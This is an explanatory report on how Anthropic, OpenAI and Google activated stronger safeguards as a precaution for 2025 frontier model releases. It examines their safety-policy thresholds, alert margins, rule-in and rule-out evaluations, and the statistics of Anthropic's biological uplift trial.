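# Safeguards activated as a precaution in the 2025 frontier AI releases

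## What is an early-warning result, and what had developers promised to do about one?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. Leading concerns include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released models that had come close to a level of ability the company had defined in advance as dangerous. Each company turned on stronger protections even though it had not concluded that a model had reached that level. It did so either because it could not show that the model was below the level or because the model had triggered an alert set at a lower one.

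The lines come from frontier safety policies, in which a developer sets out how it will keep the risks of its models acceptable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. Developers write and interpret their own policies, and they revise them often.

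Each policy rests on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and at which it requires stronger safeguards. For example, the lower of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The threshold depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. A model that recites facts anyone could look up gives little uplift, even if the facts are alarming. Developers report their tests and safeguards in a document called a system card, or a model card at Google.

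### Why a developer acts before the threshold

No test measures a dangerous ability directly, because developers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. They use stand-ins such as quizzes on laboratory methods, planning exercises on paper, and long conversations between the model and a biosecurity expert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a similar warning about trials in which people write plans with a model's help. Such trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the persistence of the person involved. Such omissions tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is.

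Tests can also underestimate a model. Testers have to elicit, or draw out, the best a model can do by using good prompts, software tools and extra training, and by removing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. If they do this badly, the model looks weaker than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says it is "extremely likely" that current evaluations either under-elicit abilities or overlook important routes to harm. The developers accept much of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Anthropic undertook to test versions of its models without safety training, and to assume that attackers might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would let them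 remove its safeguards.

Anthropic committed to a full round of tests when a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, set a target of testing at every sixfold gain and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A great deal can change between tests that far apart, so Google DeepMind (2024) proposed "early warning evaluations", tests that would alert the company before a model reached a threshold.

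An alert threshold is the result on such a test that sets off the warning. It is set below the capability threshold, and the gap between them is the warning margin, which Google calls a safety buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that an ability becomes dangerous at 80 on some scale, that tests can understate a model's ability by up to 10 points, and that models can gain up to 15 points before the next round of testing. The alert threshold can then be no higher than 80 − 10 − 15 = 55. A model that scores 60 would set off the warning. Its true ability is at most 70, which is below the danger level, but by the next round the figure could be 85. The warning is therefore a sign that time is short, and much weaker evidence that the current model is dangerous. More frequent testing reduces the 15 points, and better elicitation reduces the 10. If neither is possible, the developer has to accept more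 false alarms.

The margin also has to leave time for engineers to build and test safeguards, which takes months, and for evaluators to reach a verdict on the model. Evaluators need longer for a model near the threshold than for one far below it, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A company that waited for a firm verdict before starting on safeguards would be doing both jobs late.

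### Rule-out and rule-in evaluations

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A poor score on a rule-out evaluation shows that a model is below a threshold, but a good score is inconclusive. A rule-in evaluation is harder, and a good score on it is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

A rule-out evaluation works like the written theory test for a driving licence. Failing is enough to keep a candidate off the road, but a candidate with full marks may never have driven, and an examiner has to watch them drive to find out whether they can. Similarly, a model that cannot answer questions about laboratory protocols is unlikely to coach a novice through the work, but a model that answers every question correctly may still give advice that fails in the laboratory. More quizzes will not show the developer whether it does. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this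 "a weird one-directionality" and adds that even if a study in a real laboratory found that a model helped laypeople, some experts could still raise credible objections to calling it dangerous.

A good score is some evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose an expert thinks a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that every dangerous model would do well on a biology quiz. If half of all harmless models also do well, a good score raises the expert's estimate to about 18 per cent. If nine in ten harmless models do well, it raises the estimate to only 11 per cent. A good score therefore becomes weaker evidence of danger as harmless models get better at biology. A poor score remains good evidence that a model is harmless, provided that the testers elicited the model's best work.

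The main reason developers do not rely on rule-in evaluations instead is the effort and expense of running them. These evaluations usually involve trials with human participants, and Anthropic calls them much harder and more complex to run. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by SecureBio, which designs biological tests for AI models, defends simpler tests because developers can repeat them easily and they help to rule capabilities out. Most of Anthropic's own tests in 2025 were rule-out evaluations. Such tests can show that a model lacks a capability or leave the question open, but they can rarely show that the model has it. For one set of virology tasks, Anthropic decided that a score under 50 per cent would rule the model out, a score over 80 per cent would count towards ruling it in, and anything between would call for more evaluation.

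### The rules in force in 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each made commitments that covered this uncertain region, but they had not promised the same thing.

Anthropic's version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company released Claude Opus 4. Before that release, all its models had run under the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, a baseline that includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic requires the next level, the ASL-3 Standard, at certain capability thresholds, including the CBRN threshold described above. Its deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its security safeguards must protect the weights against most attackers, though not against a state that singles out the company.

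To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic must show that it is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The company must map the likely routes to harm, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills, elicit the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and informally forecast how far results might improve before the next round. If it cannot make that case, it "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then applies the ASL-3 Standard and checks that the model does not need the level above. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated what happened that same month. It wrote that for "a substantial period" models might not be demonstrably close to the threshold, but it would still be unable to rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If the safeguards are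 not ready, they may approve interim measures that give equal assurance. Otherwise, Anthropic must withdraw the model.

Google's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), dated 4 February, defines the one for CBRN as significant help that substantially raises the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause a mass casualty event. One of its cyber thresholds is help that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google promised to test "regularly", rather than at fixed intervals as in 2024, with an alert threshold that "flags when a CCL may be reached" by the next round of testing.

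After an alert under this framework, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL, studies the risk, and draws up a response plan, which one or more of its internal councils must approve. Google DeepMind expected most plans to centre on mitigations, its word for safeguards, and allowed that a plan might put a release on hold. But the firm requirement applies only once a model reaches the CCL. A governance body must then approve a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an appropriate level, before general release. If a model set off an alert and Google could not tell whether it had reached the CCL, the framework left the response to the plan. By the time of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, Google DeepMind had rewritten the framework, adopted the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL" for such a model, and committed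 to applying mitigations accordingly.

OpenAI had updated its framework on 15 April, and it calls its capability threshold High. In biology, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The formal definition refers to people with basic relevant training and to known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires security controls while a model with High capability is being developed and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard it did not quantify.

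OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached High. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous help) or laboratory studies. OpenAI also promised to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This is a weaker commitment than having the safeguards running on release day. The framework did not require OpenAI to treat a model as High merely because it could not rule that out. Of the three companies, only Anthropic had promised to do that.

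Each company measured "uplift" from a different baseline. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with those available in 2023. Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline for CBRN and the AI tools of 2024 as its baseline for cyber. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### The main cases

A precautionary activation occurs when a developer applies a threshold's safeguards without having concluded that the model has reached that threshold. Anthropic defended the practice as allowed by its policy, which lets it "err on the side of caution". OpenAI used similar language for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users. The table also includes an earlier release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that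 Google had launched it in late March without a model card, so outsiders had no safety results to consult then.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Risk | What the developer reported | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March (launch) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached | Deployed mitigations and tested more often |
| May | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN, chiefly biological | Could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold | Applied the ASL-3 Standard as a provisional precaution |
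| July | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical | No definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High capability | Treated the launch as High and activated the matching safeguards |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert threshold reached; more study needed to decide whether the model had reached the CCL | Added mitigations, supported by an internal safety case |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold still met; CCL not reached | Kept mitigations and more frequent testing in place |
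| August | GPT-5 (its reasoning model) | Biological and chemical | No definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High capability | Treated the model as High and activated the matching safeguards |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold met; CCL not reached | Continued mitigations as a precaution |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN | Alert threshold not reached under the revised framework | Continued mitigations as a precaution |

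## Why did Anthropic release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections it had not shown to be necessary?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, a first for the company, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN threshold. After its previous launch, in February, it had decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not shown they were necessary. It then could not show from its test results that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold to be released without them.

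### From the February warning to the May release

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 in February 2025, after a longer internal debate than usual. The company's Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous capabilities and writes a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticises. The first results for Sonnet 3.7 showed "complex patterns", and the teams went through several rounds of reporting and criticism before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says that Anthropic judged the model sufficiently far from the ASL-3 threshold, and that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

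The results behind that warning were already ambiguous. Anthropic gave trial participants 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Sonnet 3.7 as well. Participants hired through the contractor Sepal averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%, and one of them reached 91%. The model roughly doubled people's scores, yet nobody produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. On a long virology task, Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7%, between the rule-out threshold of 50% and the rule-in threshold of 80%. Some outside experts who questioned the model thought it made too many critical errors to guide anyone through the whole process, while others saw notable improvement in parts of it.

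Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported on 19 March that the company's models were "getting closer" to the ASL-3 threshold. On 31 March Anthropic added a higher CBRN threshold to its policy, for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic may release a model at ASL-3 only after checking that the model does not need the level above, and it could not check this until it had defined where that level began.

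At some point after the February launch, Anthropic decided to protect its "next, most advanced model" in advance. Its later report on activating the protections explained that it wanted to be ready before they might be required. It also expected the protections to need repeated correction and wanted to start that work early. Engineers were running the new filters in front of Sonnet 3.7 before Opus 4 came out, and the company paid outsiders who could find ways past them.

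This order of events affects what an outsider can infer from the release. A company with unfinished safeguards has a commercial reason to read an ambiguous result as harmless, because otherwise it must delay the launch. Anthropic had removed much of that pressure by preparing early. For the same reason, the release is poor evidence that Anthropic would have held a model back because of test results. The contrast with Sonnet 4 is a little more informative, since Anthropic tested the two models together and treated them differently, but its decision to act in advance had covered only the most advanced model.

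### What the tests found

Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, meaning versions saved at different points in training. Some had no training to refuse harmful requests. The company collected the highest scores from any snapshot and gave those to the people making the decision, which guards against a lucky low result. Its in-house CBRN tests covered biology only. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by government institutes in the UK and the US, and for radiological and nuclear weapons on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish. It also kept some of its own thresholds and results secret as too sensitive. The main published results that bear on ASL-3 are these:

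| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition planning trial (score relative to control group) | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable risk. 5 times or more: significant added risk | 1.53 times (regraded) | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
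| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above, but lower than Sonnet 3.7 | Above, and slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7 |
| LAB-Bench (four sets of laboratory questions) | Human level on all four | Behind Sonnet 4 on three of four | Nearing human level | Human level or better on three of four |

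Among the automated tests, the long virology tasks gave the most worrying results. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, the consulting firm Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. The model must use software tools to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen, working through many steps without human guidance. Each task concerns a different biological agent, and the model succeeds only if it completes every subtask accurately.

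On the first task Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the line Anthropic had set in advance for ruling a model in as dangerous. Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its level of concern. One reason not to conclude more is that 0.83 is the best of five attempts, and someone without training could not tell which of the five plans was the good one. Anthropic made the same argument about its creative biology test and reported average scores there instead. The improvement over earlier models also came mainly from designing genetic sequences, so it is weaker evidence that the model could coach a novice through laboratory work. On the second task Opus 4 scored 0.72, which is in the range that calls for more evaluation.

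The expert red-teaming supported the same conclusion. Deloitte staff with long biosecurity experience spent three days in extended conversations with the models, looking for where a model would help an attacker and where it would fail to. Anthropic set no pass mark and asked for a written judgement on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. The experts reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding. In February, Anthropic had said that Sonnet 3.7's errors prevented real-world success, without limiting this to "many actors". Several outside testers also said that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

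Quiz-like tests were much less informative. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology experiments, often with an image. Anthropic used its hardest format, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Opus 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, but both scored above the expert average, so a good score could no longer separate a worrying model from an acceptable one. Anthropic called the test saturated. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) disputes that description because the best score on record was then only 43.8%. Both descriptions are defensible, since a test can leave plenty of room for higher scores and still fail to show which models are worrying.

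Opus 4 did not improve on Sonnet 3.7 on the 33 knowledge questions about biological weapons. It beat the experts on 17 questions, and Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18. The difference is not meaningful, because human graders mark the answers and their marks vary. Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7 a score of 17 on the same questions in February, then listed it as 18 in May. The threshold is also so high that a model could beat specialists with doctorates on 26 of the 33 questions and still count as below it.

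Opus 4 scored below the threshold on LAB-Bench, the research organisation FutureHouse's public set of laboratory biology questions, only because it is bad at reading scientific figures. In its February card, Anthropic had declared LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling a model out, but it listed the benchmark again in May without repeating this caveat. In another SecureBio test, models had to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a working whole and evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. Each model met only one of these two requirements.

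Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, and it was confident of this. On questions about unusual engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference much smaller than the error in either score. Every model scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. A bioengineering specialist who spent two days with Opus 4 judged it unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree. It was easier to rule out the need for ASL-4 than for ASL-3 because Sonnet 3.7, the model used for comparison, was itself far from the ASL-4 threshold.

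### The planning trial, worked through

The weapons-acquisition trial comes closest to what the threshold describes, because it measures what people can do with the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies that July and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic hired participants through two contractors, Sepal and Mercor, and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude, including its extended reasoning and research tool, with its safeguards removed, but got no hints on how to use them. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

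The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported an uplift, the assisted score divided by the control score, of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The rounded scores above give 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably used unrounded ones. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer.

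Opus 4's ratio is about 10% below the bound of 2.8, a small gap for a trial of this size. The usual way to carry errors through a division is to turn each one into a fraction of its own score, square the fractions, add them, and take the square root:

- Control group: 13 ÷ 25 = 0.52
- Group with Opus 4: 13 ÷ 63 = 0.21
- Combined: √(0.52² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.56
- Error on the ratio: 0.56 × 2.52 ≈ 1.4

The uplift is then 2.5 ± 1.4, or from 1.1 to 3.9. At the low end, Opus 4 would be almost no help, and at the high end it would be far over the bound for acceptable risk. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the control group, whose error of 13 points is large relative to its score of 25%. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the uplift would have been exactly at the bound of 2.8.

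That calculation takes the printed errors at face value, and Anthropic did not say in its account of the trial what the ± stands for. It could be the spread of scores among participants, a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard error of the average (the typical distance between the average of a small group and the true average). The choice makes a large difference. If 13 points is the spread among nine people, for instance, the standard error of their average is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. Assuming groups of nine and errors that follow a bell curve, the possibilities work out roughly as follows:

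| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4 uplift, with standard error | Chance that it is really above 2.8 | Sonnet 4 uplift, with standard error | Chance that it is really above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread among participants | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 29% | 1.7 ± 0.3 | 1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 36% | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 7% |
| Standard error of the average | 2.5 ± 1.4 | 43% | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 23% |

The reading in the bottom row is the least likely. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies that individual scores varied by about 39 points around an average of 25, which would require almost everybody to score close to zero or close to 100. Scores near 100 are hard to believe because every plan contained a critical failure. On either of the other readings, there is about a one in three chance that Opus 4 was really above the bound.

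The upper bound was a fivefold gain, which, with a control score of 25%, requires an assisted score of 5 × 25 = 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, and no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. Ho and Berg pointed this out and noted that Anthropic had not given the range of the scale. Anthropic had also offered an alternative form of the upper bound, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the gain in points, the assisted group would need 25 + 80 = 105%, which is also above 100%. Ho and Berg suggested that raw uplift might instead be the gain divided by the assisted score. A fivefold gain then gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, which matches Anthropic's figure exactly. But under that definition the two forms of the bound are equivalent, and both require a score of 125%.

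The February system card offers a likely explanation. In it, Anthropic wrote that its threat analysis had produced the bounds for a "real-world" uplift trial, and that it had borrowed them for the written trial to be conservative. A fivefold gain makes sense for a chance of success. If 2 attempts in 100 would succeed without a model and 10 in 100 with it, the uplift is fivefold and the success rate is still below 100%. Rubric scores don't work this way. A plan that scores 50% is not twice as likely to work as one that scores 25%, since a single fatal mistake would make either fail. The bounds therefore lost much of their meaning when applied to the written trial. Exceeding the lower bound could still be a reason for caution, but a high score could never have shown, by Anthropic's own stated measure, that the model was dangerous.

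Anthropic had earlier set a more usable upper threshold. Before the Sonnet 3.7 trials, it registered that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capability, and that a score below 50% would indicate that people were getting several key steps wrong. Against a control score of 25%, an average of 80% is a 3.2-fold uplift. Opus 4's score of 63% would have fallen between the two thresholds. For the May trial, Anthropic reported only the uplift ratios.

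The grading also changed. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of about 2.1 in February, but the figure fell to 1.53 when Deloitte updated its rubric. This makes Opus 4's advance look much bigger, since 2.53 is 65% above 1.53 but only 20% above 2.1. A model's distance from the 2.8 bound also depends on the rubric, and Anthropic did not say that it had adjusted the bound to match. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion as Sonnet 3.7's, it would have been about 3.5. This is only a rough indication, because there is no reason to expect the two models to shift equally, but it shows that a change of rubric could move a ratio by more than the 0.27 between Opus 4 and the bound.

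### Why a score under 2.8 did not clear Opus 4

Anthropic expected risk to stay at an acceptable level if uplift was 2.8 or less, and Opus 4's uplift was below that. Anthropic nevertheless described the result as "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". To a reader who treats thresholds as pass marks, Anthropic appears to have changed the standard after seeing the result, though towards more caution.

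The decision fits Anthropic's policy better than it first appears, because the policy keeps a model at ASL-2 only if it is well below the capability threshold, with room for improvement after testing. Uplift, scored on the same rubric, had risen from 1.53 to 2.53 between two successive rounds of testing, and a further rise a third as large would have put the next result over the bound of 2.8. The trial was noisy, but Claude Opus 4 also scored above the rule-in line on one virology task, and the experts who questioned it found it more worrying than its predecessors. Together, these results make it difficult to call the model well below the threshold.

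Anthropic might have argued that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 protections because better plans matter little to people who lack hands-on laboratory skill, which written trials do not test. But it was not sure enough that this skill was a high enough barrier. The experts it had surveyed generally agreed that the skill was important, though some thought its importance was overstated. In 2024 Anthropic had run a small laboratory pilot with eight people and basic protocols, some using Claude and others only the internet. Anthropic reported that the pilot showed no benefit from Claude, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question, but it did not support the idea that novices would fail at the bench whatever advice they had. Larger laboratory trials came only later.

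Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out", so it wanted to "bias towards caution" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He had in mind a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, but with a far more destructive weapon. Kaplan argued that most of the dangerous things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions, and that a single person slipping through would be enough.

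Kaplan also told the magazine that a user could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this "might be possible". That is a stronger claim than any in the published results, where every plan had a critical flaw. Anthropic had acknowledged in its system card that it was not sure how uplift in a trial translates into the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which the card did not set out. Outsiders can therefore check the trial's arithmetic but not how Anthropic got from a score to a risk, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

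Once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the risk, its policy barred it from releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic presented the ASL-3 release as a choice that the policy permitted, but the voluntary step was its earlier decision to start building the protections before it had a result that required them.

Anthropic was also still evaluating Opus 4 at release, and it reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Activating the protections unnecessarily would therefore be much easier to undo than releasing the model without protections it needed, particularly if someone had copied the model's weights in the meantime.

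### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, both in the range that calls for more evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained "below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but the company had to rule the model out, and a score below the rule-in threshold is not enough to do that. Opus 4's score of 0.72 on the second task was also below the rule-in threshold.

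So the case for Sonnet 4 depends on the other evidence. The Deloitte experts found that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared, and clearly worse than Opus 4. They saw some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. In the planning trial its uplift was 1.70, and on the two more plausible readings of the error bars, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2.8 was between 1% and 7%. The gap between the two new models is also more certain than either model's distance from 2.8, because Anthropic measured both against the same control group, so an unusual control score would have moved both ratios together. People with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than people with Sonnet 4. If the ± is the spread among participants, the standard error on that difference is under 6 points.

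This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the participants had used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was, in Anthropic's words, "likely less capable" than the one it released. The company called the results initial and planned more testing, but did not expect this to change its decision. It did not estimate how much better the final version might have done. It had addressed a similar problem with Sonnet 3.7 in February by checking that the final model's automated scores fell within the range of the snapshots used in the trials, but it reported no such check for Sonnet 4.

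Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, thought the explanation inadequate. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he objected that Anthropic kept observing that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. He added that the company mostly did not say what its thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on, and he called the thresholds for the planning trial and the knowledge questions "absurd". His case on the thresholds is strong, because one upper bound was set where no score could reach it, and a model may beat most specialists on the quiz and still pass as harmless. His objection about Sonnet 4 is right for the virology tasks but too sweeping for the decision as a whole, because the trial compared Sonnet 4 with people who had no model, and the experts were judging added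 harm.

The main argument for clearing Sonnet 4 was its similarity to Sonnet 3.7. If Anthropic was right to clear Sonnet 3.7 in February, it was probably right to clear a slightly better model in May. But Sonnet 3.7 had itself scored in the middle zone of the virology evaluation, so any doubt about the first decision also applies to the second. The argument also gets weaker each time a company uses it. Anthropic recognized this danger when discussing its creative biology questions, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. Uplift in the planning trial rose by 11% from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Five more increases of that size would take uplift past 2.8, even though the developer could truthfully describe each model as only a little more capable than the last.

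## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as having High biological capability?

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. It treated both as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that either met the definition. Both models scored much like o3, which OpenAI had released in April and judged to be below High. OpenAI's stated reason for the agent was that each recent model was only slightly better than the last, but enough small steps could carry a model over the threshold. Anthropic had called a similar problem frog-boiling. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main reason was to prepare for later updates.

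### The warnings before the launch

OpenAI had been warning since early 2025 that its models were close to the threshold. The first warning came with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, which ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI wrote in the *deep research* system card that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to reach that point "in the near future". It graded deep research Medium on the four-grade risk scale of the Preparedness Framework then in force, because the feature could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Under that framework, a grade of High after safeguards would have barred the release.

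In April, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* repeated the warning almost word for word, but the Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model had reached High. OpenAI again found that the models could help experts with planning. It considered this risk limited because experts already know so much, but thought it might be an early sign of what was coming. Because o3 was below the threshold, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, the internal document that argues a model's protections are sufficient. It still set up a monitor for biological and chemical content before the launch.

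In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never said how it had concluded that its models were on the cusp of the High threshold, or what results would have changed its mind. The objection is fair, because "on the cusp" could describe a model just short of the threshold or one whose position the company cannot determine, and these call for different responses.

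On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) made the forecast more definite, announcing that the company expected "upcoming" models to reach High. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. OpenAI admitted that its assessments relied on assumptions about weapon-making that are hard to test. It argued that it should prepare anyway, because it was unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. OpenAI was already running early versions of those safeguards on o3 and had used the experience to improve its technical systems and human review process.

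A month before ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI had said publicly that a model like it would probably have High biological capability. The July decision therefore seems unlikely to have been a response to the agent's test results alone.

### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3. It combines deep research with the browser control of Operator, an earlier OpenAI product, and adds a terminal for running code and access to outside sources such as a user's Google Drive. For most of the biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. These are the results of the company's own tests, from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025):

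| Test | What the model has to do | Human scores | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | None reported | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing |
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 multiple-choice questions about problems in laboratory experiments | Average of 40% | No higher than earlier models, all of which beat the human average |
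| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix published laboratory protocols that contain serious errors (108 questions) | Median of 42% and consensus of 54%, from 19 scientists with PhDs | Highest of any model, but below both human scores |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on things people normally learn only by doing the work | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, and 80% for the consensus of experts | Between the two human scores, like the other models |

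Most of these tests could not separate the agent from its predecessors. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average in virology. OpenAI had already warned in April that the long-form questions were reaching saturation. On tacit knowledge, all the models scored in the same range, and o3 still scored highest in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the agent's release.

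The agent came first on only one of the four tests, ProtocolQA, and even that lead depends on a correction. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for the helpful-only version of o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. A model with web access may find the answers to a published test online, in which case its score measures searching rather than biology. OpenAI lowered o3's figure in July after doing more to remove such contamination. The agent scored below 42%, less than o3's original figure, so its lead over the corrected figure must be smaller than the correction. The correction was probably right, since an inflated score for o3 would have hidden real progress, but that progress was slight.

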